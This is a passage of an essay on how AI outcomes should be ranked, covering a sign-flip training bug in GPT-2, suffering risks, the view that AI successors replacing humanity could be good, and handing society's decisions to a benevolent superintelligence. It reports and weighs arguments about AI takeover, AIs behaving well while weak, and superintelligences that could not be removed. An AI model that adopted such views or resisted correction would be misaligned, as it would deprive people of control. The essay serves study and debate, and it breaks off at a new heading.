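A harmless version of the sign error has happened. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People compared sample continuations and picked the best. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each new continuation a score, *r*. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to maximise

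*R* = *r* − *βK*

where *K* measures how far its writing has drifted from that of the original GPT-2, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, a model may find strange strings of words that score well and mean nothing.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of *R* gives −*r* + *βK*, which favours both badly rated text and drift away from normal English, and would usually produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for *K*, and training in effect maximised −*r* − *βK*, or the worst-rated text that was still fluent. The raters were instructed to give very low marks to sexually explicit passages, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".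 They were asleep while this happened and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving labellers something like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the line.

The episode fits the near-miss argument closely. Training could push GPT-2 toward text the raters hated because the reward model had learned to recognize it, and the part of the system that kept the text fluent was working as intended. But the episode is poor evidence about catastrophe, because GPT-2 could not resist correction and anyone who read a few samples would have spotted the fault.

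Commenters in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, disagreed about how much to infer from this error. One put the chance below one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The commenter thought such an AI would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened in many of their own experiments. Another replied that the error had already occurred once, in an important system at a major company, and that extra care in future might lower the odds by only a factor of ten or so. The first commenter accepted that the bug would be more plausible if developers added an explicit goal to a system that was already very capable, but doubted that AI would develop that way. GPT-2 was a partial example of adding a goal later, since it had learned to write before OpenAI added the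 reward.

Later work gives a little more support to the worry that a reward model's preferences can reverse while it remains competent. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The models also preferred harmful advice in most cases in other fields, such as law and home safety, and one lost only about five points on a standard test of reward models.

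### Keeping away from the worst designs

Yudkowsky proposes a design principle to guard against such errors. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page he last edited in 2017, he defines a hyperexistential risk as any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far enough from any design with such an outcome that no small change leads from one to the other. An AI that maximises *V* fails this test because a single added minus sign would make it maximise −*V*. It is also open to blackmail, because an enemy who knows *V* can work out which outcome the AI ranks lowest and threaten to bring it about.

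Yudkowsky considers a patch that gives the AI the goal *U* = *V* + *W*. Under *W*, the worst possible event is for a particular meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign of *U* flips, the AI fills the universe with paper printed with the code, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Blackmailers would also threaten to print the code rather than to torture people.

The AI has a reason to remove the patch. Nobody would print the code by chance, so the event is likely only because *U* names it. The AI can best prevent the event by building a successor whose goals leave out *W*, and a single flipped sign in those goals would again be enough to cause disaster. A second patch makes *W* penalize something that people do not care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. But the designers have to balance *W* against *V*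 so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing the event and does not neglect everything people do care about. This may be possible, but it means deliberately making a superintelligence try to avoid something that doesn't matter, and the designers could misjudge how much weight to give it.

He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. A powerful early AI should carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators haven't approved. It then doesn't need a full account of human values or, above all, a list of things worse than death. If its operators train it on examples, they can give the same label, "bad", to every outcome in which people die or suffer something worse. Flipping the sign of its goal would still be a disaster, but the flipped goal would not target anything worse than paperclips.

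It is feasible to keep an AI's design far from any that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, meaning an outcome worse than extinction, because most simple goals would only kill everyone. Designers cannot keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, since any system powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably similar to one powerful enough to destroy it. The best they can do is prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. In the same way, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar to one that gets −34, but nobody worries about the similarity.

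One drawback of the principle is that nobody should ask an early superintelligence to learn human values in general, which rules out starting with Yudkowsky's own coherent extrapolated volition. Two readers of the page raise further difficulties. An AI that gives death and torment the same label would be indifferent between them if it had to choose, and it would refuse to help a patient in agony who begs to die. It may also be impossible to teach an AI what people like without teaching it what they dislike, because valuing something usually means preferring it to something else. Refusing the patient seems tolerable in a machine that performs limited tasks under supervision. The second difficulty is more serious, and Yudkowsky warns that a simple fault might still lead such a machine to the true *V*.

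### How much suffering should count

The Center on Long-Term Risk speaker rejects the argument that we should prevent s-risks first because they are by definition the worst risks. A terrible risk may be so improbable, or so hard to influence, that effort is better spent elsewhere.

A deeper objection is that suffering does not deserve special weight. If a happy life is as good as a miserable one is bad, and the future will probably contain more happiness than misery, then keeping humanity alive is a good bet. The Center on Long-Term Risk more or less agrees. It compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures, some of them horrific. The tickets are worth buying for someone who thinks the expected happiness makes up for the expected suffering. People who give suffering more weight will require more expected happiness for the same amount of suffering.

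One reply is that people don't need to settle this. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues in *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* that suffering is deeply important under virtually every plausible moral theory. DiGiovanni adds that moral theories differ less on the badness of severe suffering than on what is good, so someone unsure which theory is right has reason to prevent severe suffering. This is a fair case for doing some work on s-risks, but it doesn't establish that preventing suffering should come before preventing extinction, because the killing of eight billion people is also deeply important under nearly every moral theory.

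DiGiovanni also considers the argument that people who are unsure should first ensure that humanity survives, so that it can work out what matters. He answers that this assumes survivors will be able to act on their conclusions. In a future full of suffering, people with ordinary human values will often have lost control already.

Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, reject the argument that suffering needs no special attention because an AI aligned with human values would share the human dislike of it. They divide the dangers into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed human values, and they think people have almost entirely overlooked the third. This third case differs from a near miss because the AI would have learned exactly what people value. Such an AI might expand factory farming, spread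 wild animals and their suffering to new places, or create digital minds that suffer as a by-product, and then make those practices permanent. Leighton and Veldran also list the "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life among the dangers, so they evidently do not regard an empty universe as the solution.

Factory farming makes their point hard to dismiss, since most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but buy the meat anyway. They recommend, among other things, that governments and developers assess how AI systems affect suffering, and that humans stay in control of those systems. Under human control, flawed human values would still guide the systems, but people could at least change those values.

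### What it costs to avoid the worst

Avoiding near misses may mean giving up much of the chance of a good outcome. An AI that knows little about human values cannot easily build a utopia, and Tomasik accepts that without alignment nobody would be optimising for happiness. Fear of a near miss could therefore lead people to give up a real chance of an excellent future for one that is worth almost nothing on the common ranking. DiGiovanni doubts that work on alignment reliably reduces s-risks, because although it makes an indifferent AI less likely, it could make a near miss more likely and could give a cruel ruler an obedient machine.

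The usual reply is that avoiding the worst outcomes is a more modest aim than achieving the best, and may not conflict with it. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a subset of outcomes is easier than achieving one highly specific outcome. If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky says, only a tiny share of outcomes are good, and it makes sense for a few people to work on what happens if everyone else fails to reach one. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants this work to complement efforts to prevent extinction, not oppose them.

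Sotala and Gloor also object to Bostrom's dismissal of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom argued that if the worst case is always extinction, then under this rule everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow. They answer that extinction is not the worst case, so people following the rule should try to prevent astronomical suffering instead. Their correction is right, but maximin also ignores probability, so following it would mean giving up any amount of good to rule out a horror with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening.

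They suggest a practical measure that does not need so strict a rule: developers could give an AI a simpler *fallback goal* that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. The AI could still aim for a flourishing future, but a failure would be more likely to be disappointing than terrible. Choosing checks that people with different values would accept is difficult, as is making sure that the fallback takes over exactly when it should. Reducing suffering could be a dangerous fallback goal in a world with several superintelligences, because the others could coerce the AI by creating suffering.

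## The ranking that counts thriving AI successors as a good outcome

Supporters of the common ranking and of the suffering-focused one expect little good from an AI that does not care about people. Soares thinks it would probably leave a universe without conscious minds, and Sotala and Gloor worry that it would create minds that suffer. But on the *successor view*, the outcome could be good if an AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation of conscious, curious and happy machines across the galaxies.

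Some people hold this view because they value wellbeing regardless of who has it, and others because they value intelligence or the continuation of evolution. Neither group has to want humans to die. Someone can think a happy AI civilisation is far better than an empty universe and still do everything possible to prevent the killing of humans that would come before it. Most critics attack *successionism*, the stronger claim that AIs should replace humans.

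### Wellbeing, whoever has it

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, asks from three moral perspectives how much it matters whether we align AIs with human preferences. Total utilitarians have no reason in principle to prefer human wellbeing to anyone else's. If AIs would be just as happy either way, aligning them achieves little, and Barnett judges the value of alignment work on this view to be uncertain and plausibly about zero. People who mainly want the human species to continue should favour alignment, and also long delays if these make extinction less likely. People who mainly care about those alive today should also favour alignment, because almost nobody wants to be killed, but a delay would deprive many of them of the medical advances that AI could bring.

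Barnett finds the wish to preserve the species the least convincing of the three and calls it speciesist. He still considers human extinction terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die. He objects to people applying an argument about asteroids to AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave no civilisation behind, so on the total view almost everything would be lost. An AI that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, and the size of the loss would depend on what that civilisation was like.

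On the total view, an AI civilisation with strange goals can still have value. Wanting a luxury watch is hardly nobler than wanting another paperclip, but it is good if the person who gets the watch enjoys it. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in their work. Their satisfaction would count as good even though the paperclips would be pointless.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks people who are happy to leave the future to AIs tend to picture them as humanity's children. He says they could just as accurately be compared to corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some odd analogue of profit. That might have value of its own, but not obviously. Barnett replies that he is thinking about the AIs people are likely to build. These will learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so he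 expects their preferences to resemble human ones without matching them exactly.

### Intelligence and evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it). Sutton asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He argues that humans replaced their own predecessors and that it is arrogant to expect our form to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares also recount a quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for siding with humans over digital life.

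Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, argues that staying attached to the human form is a mistake for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a critique by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quotes Verdon as saying we should follow the "will of the universe". Hendrycks says this amounts to "might makes right". Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, because natural selection favours whatever survives and spreads, including parasites.

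Besides appealing to inevitability, Sutton has said that extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". That leaves open what makes a universe good. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an online discussion, warns against choosing some quantity, such as entropy or a formula for intelligence, and maximising it. The commenter says something has gone wrong if the mathematics favours a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. The commenter adds that a successionist doesn't have to maximise anything and might simply want to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model from 2024.

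### Five kinds of indifference

We can't tell what other minds an AI might create just from knowing that it is indifferent to people. The table shows five universes that such an AI could leave behind after killing everyone. People who use the common ranking tend to assume the last one.

| What the AI leaves behind | If wellbeing is what matters | If intelligence is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant, happy minds | Very good | Very good |
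| Simple minds in constant bliss | Very good | Worth little |
| Brilliant machines that feel nothing | Worth nothing | Very good |
| Brilliant minds in misery | Worse than an empty universe | Good |
| Paperclips and idle machinery | Worth nothing | Worth nothing |

Few people would accept everything in the right-hand column. According to someone who has followed his arguments, Verdon expects AIs to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future in which nothing was. If so, he values intelligence partly for the experiences he thinks come with it.

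Verdon also doubts that the paperclip universe could happen. In 2022 he wrote that anyone who expects an advanced AI to spread through the galaxy while spending most of its resources on low-value objects doesn't understand intelligence. His argument is plausible if the AI has rivals that use their resources better, but an AI that has already defeated everyone else can be wasteful without being overtaken.

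The top row is less controversial than it looks. Strange alien civilisations can be valuable by Yudkowsky's standard, so he and Barnett would both rank a universe of them far above a universe of paperclips. They disagree mostly about how likely an AI that hasn't been given human values is to produce the first kind.

### Pressman's two buttons

In 2025 the writer and programmer John David Pressman put numbers on the difference between an AI successor and a paperclip maximiser. The successor he describes starts from a model trained on human culture, keeps learning and finds roughly the same things rewarding as humans do. If such a species killed humanity and settled the universe, he would consider the result about 70% as valuable as what humans could have done. He deliberately favoured his own side in choosing this figure. He also says that deliberately causing this outcome would be an atrocity.

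He then imagines choosing between two buttons. Button one stands for a thirty-year pause in AI, during which he thinks nuclear war might break out. It has a 15% chance of killing 95% of people and leaving the survivors unable to industrialise again, because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. Button two stands for going ahead with AI. It has a 10% chance of killing everyone and creating a successor species that achieves 70% of what was possible. Pressman would press button two, but he would press button one if the AI were going to be a paperclip maximiser.

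Pressman argues largely from scale. A population of about 580 million on Earth would live 5.8 × 10^14 years in total over a million years. Bostrom's lower bound for a humanity that settles space is 10^34 years of life. A successor worth even 1% as much as humanity would therefore matter far more than the stranded survivors. He is wary of taking this argument too far, since it could excuse almost any successor on the grounds that the universe is big.

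However, Pressman's choices do not quite follow from his numbers. If a successful human future is worth 100, and the stranded survivors and the paperclips are each worth about 0, button one is worth 85 on average. Button two is worth 97 with a successor and 90 with a paperclip maximiser, so it is better either way. It also kills fewer of the people alive today, about 10% on average compared with 14%. Pressman therefore needs another reason to prefer button one when the danger is paperclips, such as a special value in having at least some humans survive. If the chance of extinction from AI were 20%, the better button would depend on the kind of AI, because button two would be worth 94 with a successor but only 80 with a paperclip maximiser.

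### Hedonium and the human share

Someone who cares only about pleasure might think that even a civilisation of happy robots would use the galaxies' resources poorly. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses Bostrom's idea of *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second. Human brains are far less efficient, so a superintelligence that wanted to maximise pleasure would take people apart and turn the material into hedonium. It would kill everyone, even though it would count as benevolent because it cares about sentient beings.

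As a compromise, Bostrom suggested turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but setting aside a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, and people could build civilisations lasting billions of years in the remaining one.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom later made a similar proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They think digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing out of any resource than people do. Philosophers had long used an imaginary being of this kind, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, because utilitarians would apparently have to give it everything. AI Frontiers reports that Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that would leave humans 0.01% of all resources and give the super-beneficiaries the rest. If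 resources were spread evenly over a hundred billion galaxies, the human share would be ten million galaxies, far more than the Milky Way alone.

This bargain is appealing because each side gives up very little by its own standards. A total utilitarian loses a ten-thousandth of the possible happiness, and people who want their descendants to live well get more than they could use for a very long time. But an indifferent AI has no reason to leave humans their 0.01%, so the proposal only works if people can already build an AI that honours it. Hendrycks objects that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that utilitarians would almost certainly choose super-beneficiaries over humans if they had to pick one.

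### Would anyone be there, and would they be happy?

On the wellbeing version of the view, AI successors have value only if they are conscious, though some utilitarians think satisfied preferences count even when nobody feels anything. Barnett expects consciousness to arise naturally in complex enough minds. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a computer could copy.

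Soares, by contrast, expects very few superintelligent designs to be conscious. One of Barnett's readers suggests that this difference arises because people influenced by Yudkowsky think of intelligence as a process for achieving goals, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as things humans happen to want. If they are right, octopuses prove little, because consciousness could have evolved several times in animals without being part of what makes a mind good at achieving its goals.

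Pressman thinks that whether AI successors would be conscious depends on their design. Some AI systems search through possible sequences of actions, as a chess program does, while language models draw on rich representations of the world. He doubts that search is conscious at all, so he thinks the more a future AI relies on it, the less likely its civilisation is to contain any experience. Overall, he puts the chance that AI successors would be conscious at about 80%.

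Pressman also asks whether AI successors would have the other things Yudkowsky wants from a good future. He is optimistic about boredom, which Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence alone to produce. Pressman notes that language models easily get stuck repeating the same word, and that useful agents will need some way to break such loops, which might work much like boredom. He gives a 90% chance that successors would get bored, 90% that there would be many of them rather than one, 90% that they would keep learning, and 80% that they would not simply tamper with their own reward signals. If these were independent of each other and of consciousness, the chance of all five would be about 47%. They probably aren't independent, since they all depend on how people build the AIs, but the calculation shows that an outcome can be uncertain even when each condition it requires is likely.

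Conscious successors could also be miserable. The same reader of Barnett's essay suspects that AIs would spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. Pain may be too crude to motivate a clever mind, but fear and stress might be useful. Sotala and Gloor had a similar worry about the workers of a paperclip maximiser. Barnett imagined paperclip makers who enjoy their work, but nobody knows whether real AIs would.

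### Would their values converge with ours?

Successors would be more likely to create good lives if they cared about what humans care about. Some people expect this because they think all highly intelligent minds will eventually discover the same moral truths. Häggström explains that this argument requires that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule out that all three are true.

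Carlsmith calls the "intrinsic rightness" of certain goals a bad reason to expect AIs to converge on them. If people program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. It could learn exactly what humans mean by "good" and keep losing. Acting on moral truth also might not be good for humans. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, a machine that discovered and obeyed it would turn us into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

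Minds might also converge because cooperation benefits them. In Häggström's example, a powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it comes across if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because this will lead to more paperclips. Bargains like this can change a machine's goals, but they shift them towards the goals of whoever is strongest. Carlsmith finds this kind of convergence harder to assess, and thinks it unwise to rely on it when AIs are much more powerful than humans. He is also not reassured by the record of intelligent humans committing atrocities.

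The way AIs are trained may be a better reason to hope that they could have good values. Tom Davidson argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that today's AIs are kinder and more open-minded than people because of how developers train them. He adds that a human willing to seize absolute power would probably be unusually bad, and might be vengeful or sadistic. But he is comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy, and an AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes may also be unusually bad.

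### Greenblatt's case for less value

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Barnett that AIs could matter morally but expects much less value from those that take over. In his comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that nearly all the value in the future will come from minds that deliberately set out to create it, because a given amount of computing power could produce far more wellbeing in minds designed to have good lives than in minds designed to do useful work. So the happiness of AI workers, which is a by-product, matters much less than the goals of whoever controls the future.

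Barnett doubts that humans would try very hard, because few people are utilitarians and most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families. He argues that an AI could use its resources to make itself happy, and that selfish happiness counts as much as any other. Greenblatt answers that ten billion people with selfish wishes can make good use of only a tiny part of the universe. If 10% of people wanted to create good lives and the other 90% competed for status, the 90% might spend their money on land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply.

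Greenblatt also expects humans who think carefully about morality to reach views like his more often than AIs would. Current training methods may give AIs "somewhat messed up and complex and specific values", and an AI may care about causing certain outcomes without wanting any experiences for itself. Even if humans and AIs both tried to create good experiences, they might disagree about which ones are best, and by human standards the AIs' efforts could easily be a hundred times less valuable. He says these points do not make a clear and strong case, but he thinks they are the ones that matter.

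Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, makes a simpler argument. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including his. An AI aligned with humanity would give his values a weight of one in a thousand. If an unaligned AI's values were drawn at random from the full million, his would get an average weight of one in a million. The comparison depends on the AI's values being random, which Barnett denies. Barnett also asks why Shah isn't equally worried about future generations of humans, whose values may change a lot. Shah is a little worried about them, but he expects to have more in common with them than with an unaligned AI.

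Greenblatt and Barnett disagree less than their arguments suggest. Both think that an AI takeover would lose most of the value of the future but leave well more than nothing. In an earlier exchange, Greenblatt guessed that a universe run by AIs that had taken over would be worth 10 to 30% of one under human control, and one run by aliens 50 to 90%. Barnett put unaligned AIs at 15%, on a scale where aligned AIs built immediately are worth 100%. His figure reflects everything he cares about, including the people alive now, so it is not a total utilitarian's estimate.

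### Is the view itself a danger?

Hendrycks argues in AI Frontiers that the wellbeing version of the view is more dangerous than the intelligence version because it sounds compassionate and has more supporters in AI companies. He cites Andrew Critch, a UC Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because they think AI will be morally superior and make the universe a better place. These are Critch's own estimates, not survey results. The 10% may not all be utilitarians, since someone might consider AIs morally superior for being more honest or more just.

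Hendrycks accepts that the utilitarians in these companies may not want anyone to die, but he worries about the risks they would take. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, an employee who thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness might release a system that could override the vote, and accept some chance that humans die out as a result. He calls this an insider threat. Much of his evidence is friendships, marriages and careers that link company staff to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. These ties show who has been exposed to utilitarian ideas, but not what any of them would do.

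Readers sympathetic to the movement reply that its members are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs may have no wellbeing, may suffer, or may not build a flourishing future. One reader adds that even someone who only wanted a universe of happy AIs would need to solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that probably didn't include its own happiness. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to oppose an AI takeover today. They would be much weaker if people became confident that AIs were happy and intended to stay happy, which is the case Hendrycks has in mind.

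Another reader objects that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because most people dislike its conclusion, though slave owners would also have disliked what it implies. Hendrycks prefers *eigenism*, a theory on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. It does not support replacing humans, but it has other awkward results. According to one critic, the paper that sets it out gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures put together.

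In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that successionist ideas will spread because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and believing that our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. That may be true of some believers, but their view could still be correct.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery rejects succession but doesn't dispute that AIs could have good lives. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities, and she thinks most people do too. On her view, a universe of blissful machines might rank very highly by some impartial standard, and she would still have good reason to oppose it.

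One commenter replies that humans also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents, which we try to suppress, so having a preference doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Another answers that people can keep a love of their own kind without giving up their other goals, which is not true of an urge to hurt people. This seems right as long as there is room for both humans and AIs. If there weren't, Panickssery would have to say how much happiness elsewhere she would give up for the sake of humans, and a preference for humans doesn't by itself settle how much.

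The successor view is also compatible with waiting. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, but that humans should choose it deliberately, once they understand what is at stake. Humans can still hand over the universe later if they stay in control, but they cannot take it back once they have lost control. Barnett objects that waiting is not a neutral way to keep options open, because it leaves the decision to human values and the people alive today would grow old and die in the meantime.

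## Whether being ruled by a benevolent superintelligence is a good outcome

The common ranking puts a benevolent superintelligence first but leaves open who would be in charge. A machine that cared about people might only advise them, or it might govern them. In the benevolent dictator scenario on Tegmark's list, the AI makes the rules and most people approve of how things are run. Some writers think being ruled this way is close to the best future humanity can hope for. Others think it would be a loss, perhaps a catastrophe, even if nobody ever suffered. Both sides use *handoff* or *handover* for the transfer of society's most important decisions to AI, and critics call support for it *handoverism*.

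### What a comfortable life would leave out

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He would have preferred something else, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. After three weeks of living in San Francisco, Teslo had already found this way of thinking common. She objects that people in such a world would be well looked after but would no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to be ruled this way.

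A referendum could show that people agree to be ruled by a benevolent superintelligence, or at least that those who voted yes do. Their grandchildren would still not govern themselves, because they would grow up under a ruler they had never chosen and perhaps could not remove.

The objection can hold even if the AI is always right. Suppose it gives people the laws they would have reached after a century of argument. One might still say that these laws are not their own, because people make values their own only by working them out together. Philosophers in the republican tradition reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment.

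*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) is more about effort and meaning. Zhou sat through a talk by someone he had wanted to hear and found that Claude, Anthropic's AI, had written the slides. A friend of his who had never run *Pokémon Blue* asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the video game, and had a world record after a couple of days. Teslo similarly asks how people would remain useful to one another.

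Zhou reacts in the same way to proposals for a godlike AI to arrange the universe, but no AI governs anything in the slides and speedrun examples. People might have just as little left to do if every AI obeyed its owner, and a ruling AI might deliberately leave some things to them. The loss of meaning is therefore mostly an objection to very capable AI, whoever is in charge. It is an objection to AI rule specifically only for people who find meaning in having a real say over public affairs.

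A benevolent superintelligence's mistakes could also be hard to correct. Voters can remove a bad government and dictators eventually die, but a superintelligence need not die and could probably stop anyone from removing it. One participant in a 2026 online debate imagines an AI, trained never to write erotica, that grows into a superintelligence, considers human sexuality immoral, and alters people's bodies and desires to get rid of it. This machine could count as benevolent, since it may value people's good for its own sake but be wrong about what that is.

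Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She doubts they could ever establish this. Past good behaviour would not be enough, because an indifferent machine also has reason to behave well while it is weak.

### The case for handing over decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should aim to hand decisions over to AIs in the right way, and that the danger lies in doing it wrongly. The essay appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It gives three reasons to expect AIs to make better decisions than humans. First, morality played no part in how evolution shaped humans, whereas developers can deliberately make an AI compassionate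 and honourable. Second, a superintelligence would be better at hard practical questions, such as how to divide up the resources of space or protect a large civilisation from small groups with terrible weapons. Third, it could respond in time to threats that develop faster than humans can think.

The blogger wants an AI that studies moral arguments and sometimes changes its priorities because of them, rather than one that copies the values people hold now. Almost every past society practised some cruelty that later generations found appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. People today may be making such a mistake about wild animals, whose suffering hardly anyone considers, and they could make a bigger one about digital minds.

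Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it would be enough for such an AI to advise people and let them decide, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely give it up, and they would probably ignore a machine that told them to make large sacrifices for wild animals. The errors people still make after good advice will tend to be the ones they least want to correct.

The essay also estimates how much is at stake by comparing three worlds. In an *optimal* world, someone uses the universe's resources according to the correct values. In a *compromise* world, an AI balances the moral theories that people would hold after careful reflection. If half of people would accept the total view, 30% a person-affecting view, and 20% a view on which an extra life is good only above some level of wellbeing, the AI would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions. In an *unguided* world, decisions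 are made much as they are now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

On these guesses, an unguided world is worth less than 1% of an optimal one. If failure were no worse than an empty universe, an irrevocable handoff would be worth the gamble even with only about a 1% chance of reaching the optimal world. But the blogger wants strong evidence before any handoff, which is reasonable because failure could be much worse than an empty universe.

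Most of the gap between these worlds comes from what happens in distant space. Someone with a person-affecting view may care little about whether the galaxies hold as many happy minds as possible. For that person, the case for AI rule depends largely on how much better an AI would govern the people who will exist anyway. It might govern them very well, but the essay's enormous ratios no longer apply.

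AIs have to meet several conditions before they take over most decisions. There should be good evidence that they have no hidden aims. They should have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values. They should be far more intelligent than people and better at philosophy. They should also have done well at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and have spent some time advising humans on important decisions.

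The requirement about philosophy may be the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the questions that matter most here, and if an AI reached a bizarre conclusion, they might not be able to tell a discovery from a clever mistake. The essay proposes that once people are confident of the AI's ability, they ask it whether it has found an objective truth, but they would first need a reliable way to judge that ability.

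Bentham's Bulldog also opposes giving people a permanent veto, arguing that letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not improve Carlsen's play. The comparison works if people and the AI want the same thing and differ only in skill, but people may want a veto because they are unsure whether the AI shares their goals. Even a beginner can also see who has won a chess game, while nobody has an equally clear way to see whether a superintelligence has made the right moral choice.

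### Would handoff disenfranchise people?

One objection to rule by a benevolent superintelligence is that it would still be a dictatorship, in which nearly everyone would lose their say. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers that refusing to hand over power could disenfranchise far more minds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If those minds can be happy or miserable, a society that gives them no rights excludes almost everyone in it. Handing over power could consist of giving them the vote, since they would outnumber human voters and make nearly all the decisions. The blogger considers this a natural extension of liberal principles.

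However, somebody has to create digital minds, and people could decide to create fewer. A government able to manufacture voters could win any election, even if each new voter deserved a vote. So the argument shows that it would be wrong to create a vast population of conscious minds and then ignore it, but not that people have to create such a population and let it govern them.

Another answer is a deal in which humans control the solar system and a good share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. As in Shulman and Bostrom's proposed bargain with super-beneficiaries, each side would give up little by its own standards. Humans would also still govern the places where they live. But the AIs would be much stronger, so humans would keep their share only as long as the AIs chose to honour the agreement.

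Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether having a say matters for its own sake. We don't let children vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose cancer treatments. Perhaps democracy is valuable only because it tends to produce better decisions. If having a say does matter for its own sake, the blogger adds, an AI that reasons well about morality will realise this and leave people alone.

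The comparison with children is limited because children eventually grow up and get the vote, and humans under a superintelligence never would. The essay also compares handoff to electing representatives, but voters can replace their representatives at the next election. Even if an AI wisely left people alone, a republican would say that they were free only by its permission.

### Rule by whoever owns the AI

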